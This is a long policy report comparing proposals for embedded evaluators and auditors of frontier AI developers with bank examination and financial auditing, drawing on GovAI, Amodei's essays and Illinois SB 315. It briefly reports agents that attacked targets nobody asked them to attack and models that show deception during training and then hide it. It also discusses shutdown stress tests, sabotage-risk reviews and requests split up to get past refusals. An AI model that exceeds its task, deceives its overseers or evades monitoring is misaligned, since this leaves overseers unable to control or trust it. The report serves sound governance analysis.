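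A yearly visit would be too little for a bank with thousands of departments. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) therefore keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at the AI governance organisation GovAI. Each team of examiners plans a year of reviews of specific areas, for example cybersecurity in spring and commercial lending in autumn. Between reviews, the examiners meet managers and read the bank's internal risk reports, some of which arrive daily.

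Banks and AI developers share the worry that if they show an outsider a frank legal memo, they may later have to give it to people who are suing them. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a bank that gives privileged documents to its supervisor keeps the privilege against everyone else. A private evaluator cannot offer this protection. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, which a federal court ordered to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach.

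Physical arrangements can protect other secrets. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, the bank must provide a lockable room with workstations, and the inspectors get read-only access to its systems.

### Grades and stress tests

Examiners sum up a bank's condition in a rating called CAMELS, which stands for capital, asset quality (roughly, whether borrowers will repay), management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk. They grade each of these, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5. The overall grade is not an average, so a profitable bank with plenty of capital can still do badly if examiners distrust its management. A bad grade raises the bank's deposit insurance premium and can block it from buying other banks.

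An AI evaluator could grade how well a developer manages risk in much the same way, even before anyone can reliably measure how dangerous a model is. That grade would deserve less trust than one given to a bank's managers, because bank examiners also judge five other components that rest largely on figures, and they have well over a century of bank failures to learn from.

The stress test is the most mathematical part of supervision. The Federal Reserve calculates how a severe recession would affect each large bank. In 2025, it tested 22 of them against 10% unemployment and a fall in house prices of about a third. The calculation centres on a bank's capital ratio, which is roughly its shareholders' money divided by its loans and other assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The result then sets a requirement called the stress capital buffer:

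buffer = (starting ratio − lowest ratio during the test) + a year's planned dividends,

with dividends measured against the same assets, and a floor of 2.5%. Suppose that a bank starts at 12%, falls to 9% in the test and plans dividends worth 0.6%. Its buffer is

(12% − 9%) + 0.6% = 3.6%.

The bank adds this to a basic minimum of 4.5%, so it needs a ratio of 8.1%. If its ratio falls below 8.1%, limits on its dividends and bonuses apply automatically. The largest banks must also add a surcharge.

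AI tests have no such formula. When a model does badly, the consequence depends on a safety framework that the developer wrote and can change.

### One weakness, from discovery to order

Most of what examiners find concerns something duller than a recession. Suppose that the team at a large bank asks how much the bank would lose if a certain hedge fund failed. Three departments give three different figures, and the bank needs nine days to reconcile them. Nobody has lost any money. At a national bank, the case would then go roughly like this:

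1. The examiners find out whether this was a one-off. They pull records on other clients, question the staff and discover that each department lists clients under different names.
2. They discuss the finding with managers and send the bank a "matter requiring attention", a written demand for correction. The OCC's format has five parts: the concern, its cause, the likely consequence of doing nothing, the action required, and the bank's commitment to take it by a certain date.
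3. The bank merges its client records. The examiners test the new system, and they close the matter only when they have seen it work for a while.
4. If the bank misses its deadlines, or the weakness is severe, the OCC can start formal proceedings under 12 U.S.C. 1818. It serves a notice of charges, the bank can contest them at a hearing, and the OCC can then order the bank to stop the practice and repair the damage. Most banks consent without a hearing.
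5. A bank that disobeys the order faces daily fines, and the OCC can ask a court to enforce it. The agency can also remove executives whose misconduct meets the legal test.

The matter requiring attention in step 2 is not itself a legal order, but banks usually comply because they know about steps 4 and 5. An evaluator inside an AI company could carry out step 1 and write a letter much like the one in step 2, but the company could ignore it without facing anything like steps 4 and 5.

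Even with legal authority, examiners can wait years for a bank to fix its problems. In October 2020, the OCC fined Citibank $400 million for long-standing failures in risk management and data handling, and ordered an overhaul. In July 2024, it fined the bank another $75 million for making too little progress on the overhaul.

### Secrecy, fees and careers

Most of this is confidential, including ratings, examination reports and matters requiring attention. A bank may not publish even a good rating. The agencies fear that bad news could start a run on a bank, and they expect bankers to be franker in private. But formal orders are normally public, as are stress test results.

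Bank examiners can keep their findings secret and still be effective because they can compel a bank to act. An evaluator without that power has little leverage besides publicity. People who want to copy bank examination for AI should therefore be careful about copying its confidentiality. Without similar enforcement powers, it would shield AI developers from publicity and leave evaluators with little other way to influence them.

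Banks pay for their own supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) gets no money from Congress and charges national banks a fee twice a year, based mainly on their assets. It has long added a surcharge for banks with poor ratings, so an unfavourable finding brings the OCC more money, whereas a financial auditor who reports one risks losing the client. A bank can change its regulator by changing its charter, but otherwise it has no say in who examines it.

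Other rules limit how close an examiner can get to one bank. The OCC moves the lead examiner at a large bank after at most five years. Under 12 U.S.C. 1820(k), for one year after leaving government, a senior examiner may not take paid work from a bank he or she recently supervised. Congress passed that ban in 2004, after the OCC's lead examiner at Riggs Bank had gone to work for Riggs. Anyone who breaks the ban risks a fine of up to $250,000 and up to five years' exclusion from the industry.

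A cooling-off rule for AI evaluators would need to cover more cases. Charnock and colleagues also worry that an evaluator could take a developer's secrets to a competitor, and they suggest a cooling-off period for that case as well.

### Lighter supervision since 2025

Since 2025, the American agencies have been narrowing the kind of supervision that AI reformers want to copy. They stopped examining banks for "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity would drive customers away. In October 2025, the OCC and the FDIC proposed to limit matters requiring attention to violations of law and practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. In principles published the following month, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to focus on material financial risks and spend less effort on procedures and paperwork. It also planned to cut its Washington supervision staff by about 30% by the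 end of 2026, and made it easier for a large bank with one poor grade to count as well managed. The OCC dropped its fixed examination requirements for community banks from January 2026.

Supporters of these changes argue that examiners had raised too many minor complaints about process and missed the risks that cause banks to fail, as at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Michael Barr, who led supervision at the Federal Reserve until early 2025, warned that weaker supervision would let risks build up unnoticed. The dispute matters for AI because much of what an embedded evaluator could usefully find would concern process. For example, an evaluator might find a gap in how a company monitors its AI agents before the gap has harmed anyone. Under a rule for AI like the one proposed for banks in October 2025, the company could argue that the potential harm was too speculative to require a fix.

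AI itself has also disrupted bank supervision. From 2011, Federal Reserve guidance called SR 11-7 told banks how to control the risks of their statistical models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2, which leaves out generative AI and AI agents, according to *The model-risk carve-out* (Singh, 2026). A month later, regulators postponed some cybersecurity examinations at large banks because the banks' staff were busy with weaknesses that Anthropic's Mythos model could find in their software. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes unnamed insiders who denied that the delay meant less oversight. Bank examiners have a strong method for examining a company from the inside, but copying them would not supply a ready-made standard for judging a frontier model.

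### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's September essay mainly argues for slowing down, and it proposes embedded evaluators to check that companies do. He was concerned that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement, and that in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar tendencies could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

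He wanted companies to take long enough to make each model safe, but did not ask them to stop training models. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The first step makes it possible to verify the other two. A company that agrees to slow down needs some assurance that its competitors are doing the same, and an outsider who sees the training runs could provide it.

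Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Its evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. According to Charnock and colleagues, Amodei offered the evaluators desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's internal risk staff. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, privileged or commercially sensitive details from their reports, but not findings just because they were unfavourable.

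The comparison with banking takes up half a sentence, in which Amodei writes that the industry "sometimes involves regulatory 'supervisors' embedded along with employees". The word "regulatory" is important because bank supervisors work for the government, whereas METR, the evaluator he names as an example, is a private nonprofit.

His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), narrows that gap. Published on 30 November, it outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and general rules for pacing development. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Hot Air, 2026), a hostile column, summarises some of the details. A company would have to assess the risks before it trained a new frontier model or used one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test for dangers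 such as biological weapons and loss of control. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block release, internal use or training after a defined administrative process.

That last power is much like the OCC's power to issue orders. The speed limit has no obvious banking equivalent. It might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026).

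*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes two further conditions. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he does not want compliance with it to shield a company from lawsuits. Both conditions would burden Anthropic too, which makes it harder to dismiss the outline as a plan to burden competitors. Hot Air dismisses it anyway, arguing that the evaluators who would gain power have close ties to Anthropic.

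Others think the outline is too weak. Congressman Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz supports the outline's aims but asks how the tests and audits would be enforced. He also thinks developers have given evaluators some access, but not full employee-like access, because they have intellectual property to protect.

### Private evaluators or public officials

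Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, reached a similar conclusion without mentioning banks. Like Apollo Research, he thinks that testing the finished model can come too late, so he wants the American government to oversee the developers themselves. He wants a few outsiders to be present at all times, reading internal messages and logs and asking executives for interviews, with a direct line to someone in government who can intervene. He criticizes access that depends on the developer's goodwill as "no system of governance".

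But he would give the job to private evaluators, for four reasons. The government lacks the expertise. Several departments are fighting over AI policy, and a team built inside a department that loses would be wasted. Evaluators already know staff at the leading companies, who would stop talking openly if an intelligence agency were involved. He also considers it too intrusive to station officials in private companies, as the Chinese Communist Party does.

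Bank examination is good evidence against the fourth reason. Federal examiners have inspected the books of private American banks since the 1860s without making the banks part of the government, largely because statutes limit what examiners may do with what they learn. The first reason is stronger. The OCC can train an examiner over years in work that changes slowly, whereas a new AI agency would have to hire people whom AI companies also want and can pay far more.

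Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, takes the banking precedent more literally than Amodei does. He wants Congress to create a public agency whose supervisors would work inside each frontier developer from the earliest stages of a model's design. They would judge how well the company's leaders manage risk and could compel it to fix any problems they found. Lead supervisors would move on after three years instead of the OCC's five, because AI changes faster than banking. Hughes thinks social media regulation failed because it took on too many problems at once, so he wants Congress to start with model safety alone.

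Hughes also proposes stress tests. A company would have to prove that its staff could override or shut down its systems if they gained control of, say, a power grid or a payment network. The company would not see the scenario beforehand. The Federal Reserve publishes its scenarios each year before the test, although Hughes describes them as similarly secret. It has traditionally applied them to the loans and investments a bank held at the end of the previous December, so the bank learns the scenario too late to change those holdings. The Federal Reserve did keep the models that it uses to estimate losses in each scenario largely secret, but in October 2025, after banks had sued over the secrecy, it proposed to publish those too.

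Keeping test scenarios secret may suit AI better than banking. A developer that knew the scenario could rehearse its staff or train the model on similar cases in the weeks before the test. But companies would have a fair complaint if a secret test could stop a release. An agency could partly address this by publishing the scoring rules before the test and the scenario afterwards.

Hughes and Leicht also disagree about the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require the largest AI companies to hire federally certified evaluators for continuous safety reviews. Leicht would gladly use much of its text. Hughes objects that companies would still choose and pay their evaluators, as banks did with the rating agencies that misjudged mortgage securities before 2008. He concedes that public supervisors have also failed: some found dangers and did not act, and others came under pressure from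 the banks they supervised.

### GovAI's seven questions

A contract that gives an evaluator "employee-like access" has to specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that a developer and its evaluator have to settle, and recommend answers. The table compares these recommendations with the rules for large American banks.

| Question | Recommended for AI developers | Large American banks |
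|---|---|---|
| What may the outsiders examine? | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment | All the affairs of the bank |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with access like that of the company's own risk assessors | The same sources, with power to question officers under oath |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Continuously |
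| What prompts a closer look? | Serious incidents and major changes | Whatever the agency considers necessary |
| What terms apply? | A contract agreed in advance | Statutes and regulations |
| What does the public learn? | A detailed report at least every quarter | Formal orders and stress test results |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior employee, then the board; later also the government | The bank's board and the agency, which can issue orders |

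The first row is the narrowest. The paper concentrates on how developers use AI inside their own companies, and it recommends that later assessments cover more, for example how well a company protects its model weights. Alignment here means whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to check this during training, because a model can show deceptive behaviour halfway through and hide it by the end. They also want evaluators to test whether current alignment methods will still work on the more capable models expected over the following year.

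The company could refuse an access request only for a specific reason, which it would have to share with the evaluator. The paper favors a continuous presence because a company's AI systems change constantly, and periodic reviews leave gaps in which nobody is looking. It argues that visits at the developer's discretion are useful for trying out new kinds of assessment but give weak assurance over time, partly because a company may invite evaluators when it expects good news. If a permanent team is not yet possible, the paper accepts regular reviews of flexible length, with extra ones after serious incidents.

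The recommendation on publicity differs most from banking practice. Evaluators would keep control of their reports, list recommendations that the company had not acted on, and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The company would then publish a response plan and report on its progress. This is a sensible substitute for the power to issue orders, which the evaluators would lack. It may also make employees more guarded, and the paper warns that staff could move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators cannot see.

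### An invitation or a legal power

GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* traces supervision back to bank oversight and identifies its two elements as information gathering and discretionary authority, meaning the freedom to decide what a particular company must do. The voluntary programmes provide only the first. An embedded evaluator might have the same access as an OCC examiner and report a serious weakness, but the company could still decide not to fix it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, compares this with banking before the 2008 crisis, when risks could be discovered without anyone acting on them.

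A bank cannot dismiss its examiner, but an invited evaluator's access depends on a contract, which may also limit what the evaluator can publish, as METR's terms at Anthropic illustrate. Examiners also have more power to get information, because bank employees know that misleading them can be a crime. An evaluator who suspects that a company is withholding logs can only complain, resign or write about it.

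Banks also receive benefits in return for accepting examination. The government insures their deposits, and the Federal Reserve lends to them in emergencies. The public therefore bears part of the loss when a bank fails, which gives it a reason to examine banks. AI developers have no comparable benefits to lose. The case for inspecting them rests on the harm they might do to others, as it does for nuclear plants. A government that wanted more leverage over them would have to create it, for instance by licensing large training runs.

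Defenders of voluntary embedding mostly accept this criticism but see the practice as a first step towards law. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express) quotes Amodei's reasoning that passing laws takes time and AI is advancing quickly, so companies should set standards in parallel. He also called on governments to require other developers to match Anthropic's commitment. Leicht, who wrote before the November elections and expected little from Congress, outlines a route that starts with the White House phoning a company to ask it to admit evaluators. Contracts and an industry body with agreed standards come next, followed by a statute.

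A good practical reason to start this way is that nobody knows yet which logs an AI examiner should read first, how many people a team needs, or how to test a company's monitoring without setting off false alarms. A law written before anyone has tried would probably get these details wrong, and the people who learn them now could later staff a public agency. Illinois has already moved part of the way with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law, as Charnock and colleagues report.

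Banking history offers some support for private inspection too. In 1906, after a large local bank failed, the Chicago clearing house, through which banks settled payments with each other, hired an examiner to inspect its members. Clearing houses in other cities copied the idea. The examiner had no statutory power, but a bank that lost its membership would have found it hard to do business. An industry body for AI could only work that way if exclusion harmed developers, perhaps because large customers or insurers refused to deal with non-members. The Chicago bankers were also adding to public examination, which had existed for decades, whereas AI developers would for now be replacing it.

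The first step may also be the last, because a company that already has evaluators in the building can tell legislators that the problem is under control. Charnock and colleagues also point out that, while participation is voluntary, companies that take part risk lawsuits and embarrassment that those staying out avoid. Amodei's support for legislation counts in his favour here. But the FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI has partly endorsed, would let a company pick its evaluator from a certified list, whereas national banks have never picked their examiners.

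## Financial auditors and the case for copying them

The FRONTIER Act would let a company pick its own evaluator from an approved list. Financial auditing works in a similar way, since a company listed on an American stock exchange chooses and pays the accounting firm that checks its accounts. This conflict of interest has contributed to some major failures. Yet investors still put money into companies whose books they have never seen, partly because an auditor has checked them. Most companies on the New York Stock Exchange were already hiring auditors before Congress required it in the 1930s, because audited accounts made it easier to raise money.

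### From the books to an opinion

An audit begins with claims by the company's managers. They prepare the financial statements, which show what the company owns and owes, what it earned and where its cash went. Suppose a machinery maker's accounts include $300 million that customers have yet to pay. With that one figure, the managers claim that the customers exist, owe the money and will probably pay it, and that no unpaid bills have been left out.

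The auditors check these claims against a standard that the company did not write. American companies use generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), which come from a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board. GAAP includes rules on when a company can record income from a sale. If the machinery maker ships a machine on 30 December and the customer may return it until March, those rules determine whether the income belongs to this year or the next.

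The auditors then ask where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. Sales deserve extra attention if the managers' bonuses depend on them. For each risk, the auditors test the internal controls, which are the company's own procedures for preventing and catching errors. The machinery maker may require a signed delivery note before anyone records a sale. The auditors pick a few dozen sales, look for the notes, and find out who can override the system. If the control works, they need less direct evidence about the sales figure.

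Financial auditors always need some evidence for a company's accounts. They write to customers to ask how much they owe the company, ask the bank to confirm the company's balance, and watch staff count the machines in the warehouse. They prefer evidence from outsiders because a manager can forge an internal document more easily than a bank's reply.

Auditors of larger listed companies also give an opinion on whether the controls over financial reporting work. This part of the audit is the closest to reviewing an AI developer's safety practices, because it covers how the company operates and not just the figures it produces.

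Auditors aim for "reasonable assurance" that financial statements contain no material misstatement. Auditing standards describe this as a high but not absolute level of assurance, and auditors don't recheck every transaction to reach it.

### A threshold in dollars

Materiality is the size above which an error would matter to someone relying on the accounts. The US Supreme Court gave the legal test in 1976: a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think that it significantly altered the "total mix" of information. Auditors need a number to plan their work, and a common rule of thumb is 5% of profit before tax. If the machinery maker earned $200 million, the threshold is

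5% × $200 million = $10 million.

Several small errors could together exceed the overall limit, so auditors set a lower limit for each account, often between 50% and 75% of the overall one. If the overall limit is $10 million and auditors use 60%, the limit for the $300 million of unpaid bills is $6 million.

How many bills do they have to check? One method treats the $300 million as 300 million separate dollars, draws some of them at random, and examines the bill to which each one belongs. If $6 million of the total is false, each draw has a 2% chance of landing on a false dollar. The chance that *n* draws all miss is 0.98ⁿ, and auditors who accept a 5% risk of missing the problem need

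0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ 149.

If the auditors make 149 draws and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that less than $6 million is false. But if $1 million of the bills were false, the same sample would miss all of them about 61% of the time. The auditors accept this because an error of $1 million would hardly change anyone's view of the company.

The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise a false bill when they see one. If a forged delivery note supports the bill and an accomplice confirms it when the auditors write to check, they may miss the fraud however many bills they sample.

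The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, warned in 1999 against relying on the 5% rule alone to decide whether an error is material. A $2 million error may be material if it turns a small loss into a profit, triggers a bonus or hides a bribe.

An AI evaluator can do the same arithmetic. If 149 randomly chosen requests produce no harmful answer, the evaluator can rule out a failure rate above 2% on requests of that kind. But 2% would be far too high for a model that answers millions of requests a day, and attackers do not choose their requests at random. Nobody has agreed what failure rate would be low enough, so an AI evaluator has no equivalent of the $6 million figure that the auditors used to calculate their sample size.

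### What auditors can say

The auditors can reach four kinds of opinion:

- An unqualified or "clean" opinion: the statements are fair in all material respects.
- A qualified opinion: they are fair except for a specific problem.
- An adverse opinion: they are not fair.
- A disclaimer: the auditors could not get enough evidence to give an opinion.

Even a clean opinion can come with a warning that the company may not survive the next year. Since 2019, auditors of large listed companies have also had to describe the most difficult judgements they made.

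The SEC generally refuses accounts that carry a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion or a disclaimer of opinion. A listed company that disagrees with its auditors therefore usually corrects the figures before publishing them. Auditors cannot order a company to change its accounts, but the SEC's refusal gives them a great deal of leverage. An AI evaluator could gain similar leverage if a regulator, an insurer or a large customer refused models that lacked a clean report.

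### What changed after Enron

Enron, an energy trading company, hid debts and losses in partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for consulting and other work. An audit partner who upset Enron's managers risked losing both fees.

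Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Staff at its auditor, Andersen, had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing listed companies, and it had almost no business left by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Also in June 2002, WorldCom, another Andersen client, disclosed that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, a problem found by its own internal auditors.

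Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a month later. It changed the relationship between a listed company and its auditor in several ways.

| | Before 2002 | Under Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the auditors | Other accounting firms, under the profession's own rules | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects firms and disciplines them |
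| Consulting for audit clients | Allowed in most forms | Banned for bookkeeping, financial systems design, valuations, internal audit and several other services |
| How long a partner may lead an audit | Seven years under the profession's rules | Five years |
| Who hires the auditors | Often the managers | An audit committee of independent directors, which also sets their pay |
| Who answers for the accounts | The company | The chief executive and finance chief personally, with prison for certifying accounts they know to be false |

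The Act also made it unlawful for a company's officers to mislead its auditors. It did not limit how long the accounting firm itself may audit the same company, and some firms have done so for decades. Companies still pay their own auditors, although an experiment with environmental auditors in India suggests that auditors become more honest when someone else pays them.

The White House Accord's four layers closely resemble those of a listed company under this law: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Accord has no equivalent of the PCAOB, the published opinion or the executives' personal liability. The companies will also be hiring auditors before they have settled what the auditors should check. By the December deadline for hiring an auditor, the signatories have agreed to announce a "roadmap and timeline" for their technical controls,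 according to the White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The minimum standards for those controls are due a month later.

### Who audits the auditors

The PCAOB is a private nonprofit that Congress created and the SEC controls. The SEC appoints its board and approves its budget, and listed companies and brokers pay for it through a compulsory fee. Every year, the PCAOB inspects accounting firms with more than 100 listed clients. It inspects smaller firms at least every three years. By law, it must publish a report on each inspection.

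Its inspectors reopen the files of selected audits. Their most serious finding, which appears in Part I.A of the report, is that the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. The accounts themselves may still have been right. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the shares of inspected audits with this deficiency:

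| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| The Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB inspected 64 audits from each of the Big Four in 2025. It chose most of them because they seemed risky and a few at random, so the 8% rate does not apply to all of these firms' audits. Smaller firms do worse, and the rate across all inspected firms was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that a separate inspection programme for the auditors of brokerage firms found fault with 66% of the audits it selected in 2025.

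The Big Four's sudden improvement has raised suspicions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the fall from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000, so either the audits or the inspections must have changed. The PCAOB published a staff study to explain a smaller improvement a year earlier, but it offered none this time. The four reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Firms have 30 days to contest a draft report, and the post suggests that some may have persuaded the board to remove findings.

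EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Big Four's rate was also only 12% in 2020, as Thomson Reuters notes, so a low figure is less unusual than the last three years alone suggest. The law keeps the negotiations between the PCAOB and the firms confidential, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

The doubts are stronger because the PCAOB has been under attack. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one member of its board. According to Canadian Accountant, its budget fell by 9% and its staff by about 5%. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and that its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million.

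A similar body for AI auditors would probably face similar trouble. The PCAOB has more than 20 years of experience and its own source of income, but a change of government was enough to make people doubt its findings.

### What a clean opinion does not show

On 24 February 2023, KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank's accounts a clean opinion. The bank failed 14 days later. It had lost about $15 billion on bonds that it planned to hold until they matured, nearly as much as its shareholders' entire stake. GAAP allowed the bank to leave these losses off its balance sheet as long as it reported them in the notes, which it did. An auditor's opinion covers whether the accounts follow the rules, not whether the business is safe, so a bank close to collapse could still receive a clean one.

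An AI developer could pass an audit in the same way by faithfully following a safety framework that was too weak.

Auditors also miss a lot of fraud, even though they are supposed to look for fraud large enough to matter. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors exposed about 10% of the cases that the company's own leaders did not reveal, compared with about 17% for employees and about 7% for the SEC.

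In 2024, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported on 1,921 fraud cases from around the world. External auditors had uncovered 3% of them and tips 43%. That looks even worse for auditors than the older figure, but the typical case was an employee stealing from an employer, and the median loss was $145,000. Audits of large companies have thresholds in the millions and are not designed to find thefts of that size.

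The same three economists later used Andersen's collapse to estimate how much fraud goes undetected (*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, 2024). All of the firm's clients needed new auditors, and investors, regulators and journalists were suspicious of those clients. If more old frauds came to light at these companies than at others, the difference would indicate how many usually stay hidden. The economists concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that around 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

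These figures somewhat understate what auditors contribute, because they leave out frauds that managers never attempted because an auditor was coming and errors that companies corrected before publication. Still, AI oversight built on audits should also protect employees who report problems, since employees uncovered more frauds than auditors did. Illinois's new AI law combines audits with protection for these employees. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an anonymous reporting channel that large developers must maintain, with monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern.

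### Why copy auditors at all

The best argument for the audit model is that audits make honest companies' claims more precise, and most companies are honest most of the time. This benefit doesn't depend on auditors being good at catching liars. Managers start keeping delivery notes when they know somebody will ask for them. An AI developer that expected an annual audit would similarly need records of which models it had tested, who had approved a release, and when someone had switched off the monitoring.

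Private firms can also recruit faster than governments, pay closer to what AI companies pay, and work in several countries without a treaty. Companies already share sensitive information with auditors, who have a professional duty to keep it confidential. And investors can sue an auditor that approved false accounts in a public share offering, which gives the firm a reason not to approve them just to keep a client.

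*Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, takes up most of these points. It defines an AI audit as two jobs that rely on deep, secure access to private information. Auditors verify the developer's claims about safety and security, as financial auditors verify managers' figures. They also evaluate the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, including regulations, industry best practice and the developer's own policies. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

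Brundage and colleagues borrow several details of their proposal from older professions. A developer could show an especially sensitive document to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Standard terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving from an auditor to a developer or the reverse. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards.

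Financial accounts usually describe a year that has already ended, but an AI developer may change its model the week after an audit. The paper therefore proposes that each conclusion state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For example, a conclusion that assumes a certain filter is running would expire when the company switches the filter off.

The paper is at its best on how a correct audit can mislead. It calls these mistakes abstraction errors and describes four kinds:

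- The auditors examine the company's best-known model, while a riskier one runs internally with broader permissions.
- They test the model with one set of filters and tools, and the company later changes the set.
- Each part of a system is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation and still help with it in pieces, across several.
- The product has good security, but the computers that store the model weights do not.

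Enron's auditors faced something like the first problem, since much of the trouble lay in partnerships outside the accounts. Accounting rules now require companies to include many such entities. AI audits have no similar rule for which models belong to the "whole" that an auditor examines, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at how a company allocates all its computing power. An undisclosed large training run would leave a gap in those records.

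### What each assurance level allows a reader to conclude

Accountants already offer different levels of assurance. In a "review", which costs less than an audit, they mostly question managers and look for unusual patterns, and they report only that they found nothing to suggest a material error. Brundage and colleagues apply the same idea to AI with four assurance levels.

| Level | Access and method | What a reader may conclude |
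|---|---|---|
| 1 | A limited examination that relies heavily on what the company provides | A particular system had certain properties at the time |
| 2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and attention to the company as a whole | The company's main risks look as the auditors describe them, unless it has seriously deceived them |
| 3 | The full range of relevant systems and procedures, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | The same, with greater confidence and fewer gaps |
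| 4 | Access deep and continuous enough to look for deliberate concealment | The company has not deceived the auditors about anything that matters |

The paper counts a review by the evaluator METR among the first level-one audits. METR examined a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage its work. Without the level number, a reader who saw the word "audited" might have imagined something closer to level three.

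Level four requires more than financial auditors deliver. They have legal backing, a detailed standard and a century of practice, yet they and everyone else seem to miss most corporate frauds. An AI audit that could rule out serious deception would be a considerable achievement. Until such audits exist, a government that needs protection against a dishonest developer will also have to rely on other safeguards, such as whistleblowers or inspectors with legal powers.

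### Illinois, California and Congress

Illinois was the first American state to require audits of frontier AI developers. Under SB 315, a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and assesses the internal controls meant to ensure compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

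Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, says the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor needs technical expertise in AI safety and cannot have a financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days, a summary and a redacted report become public and go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the software distributor Carahsoft. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones.

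The weak point of the Illinois audit requirement is the standard auditors apply. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied". The law mainly requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, so a company with strict, specific rules can fail more easily than one with vague rules. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In accounting, that phrase refers to a specific set of rules, but AI has no agreed safety standard to go with it.

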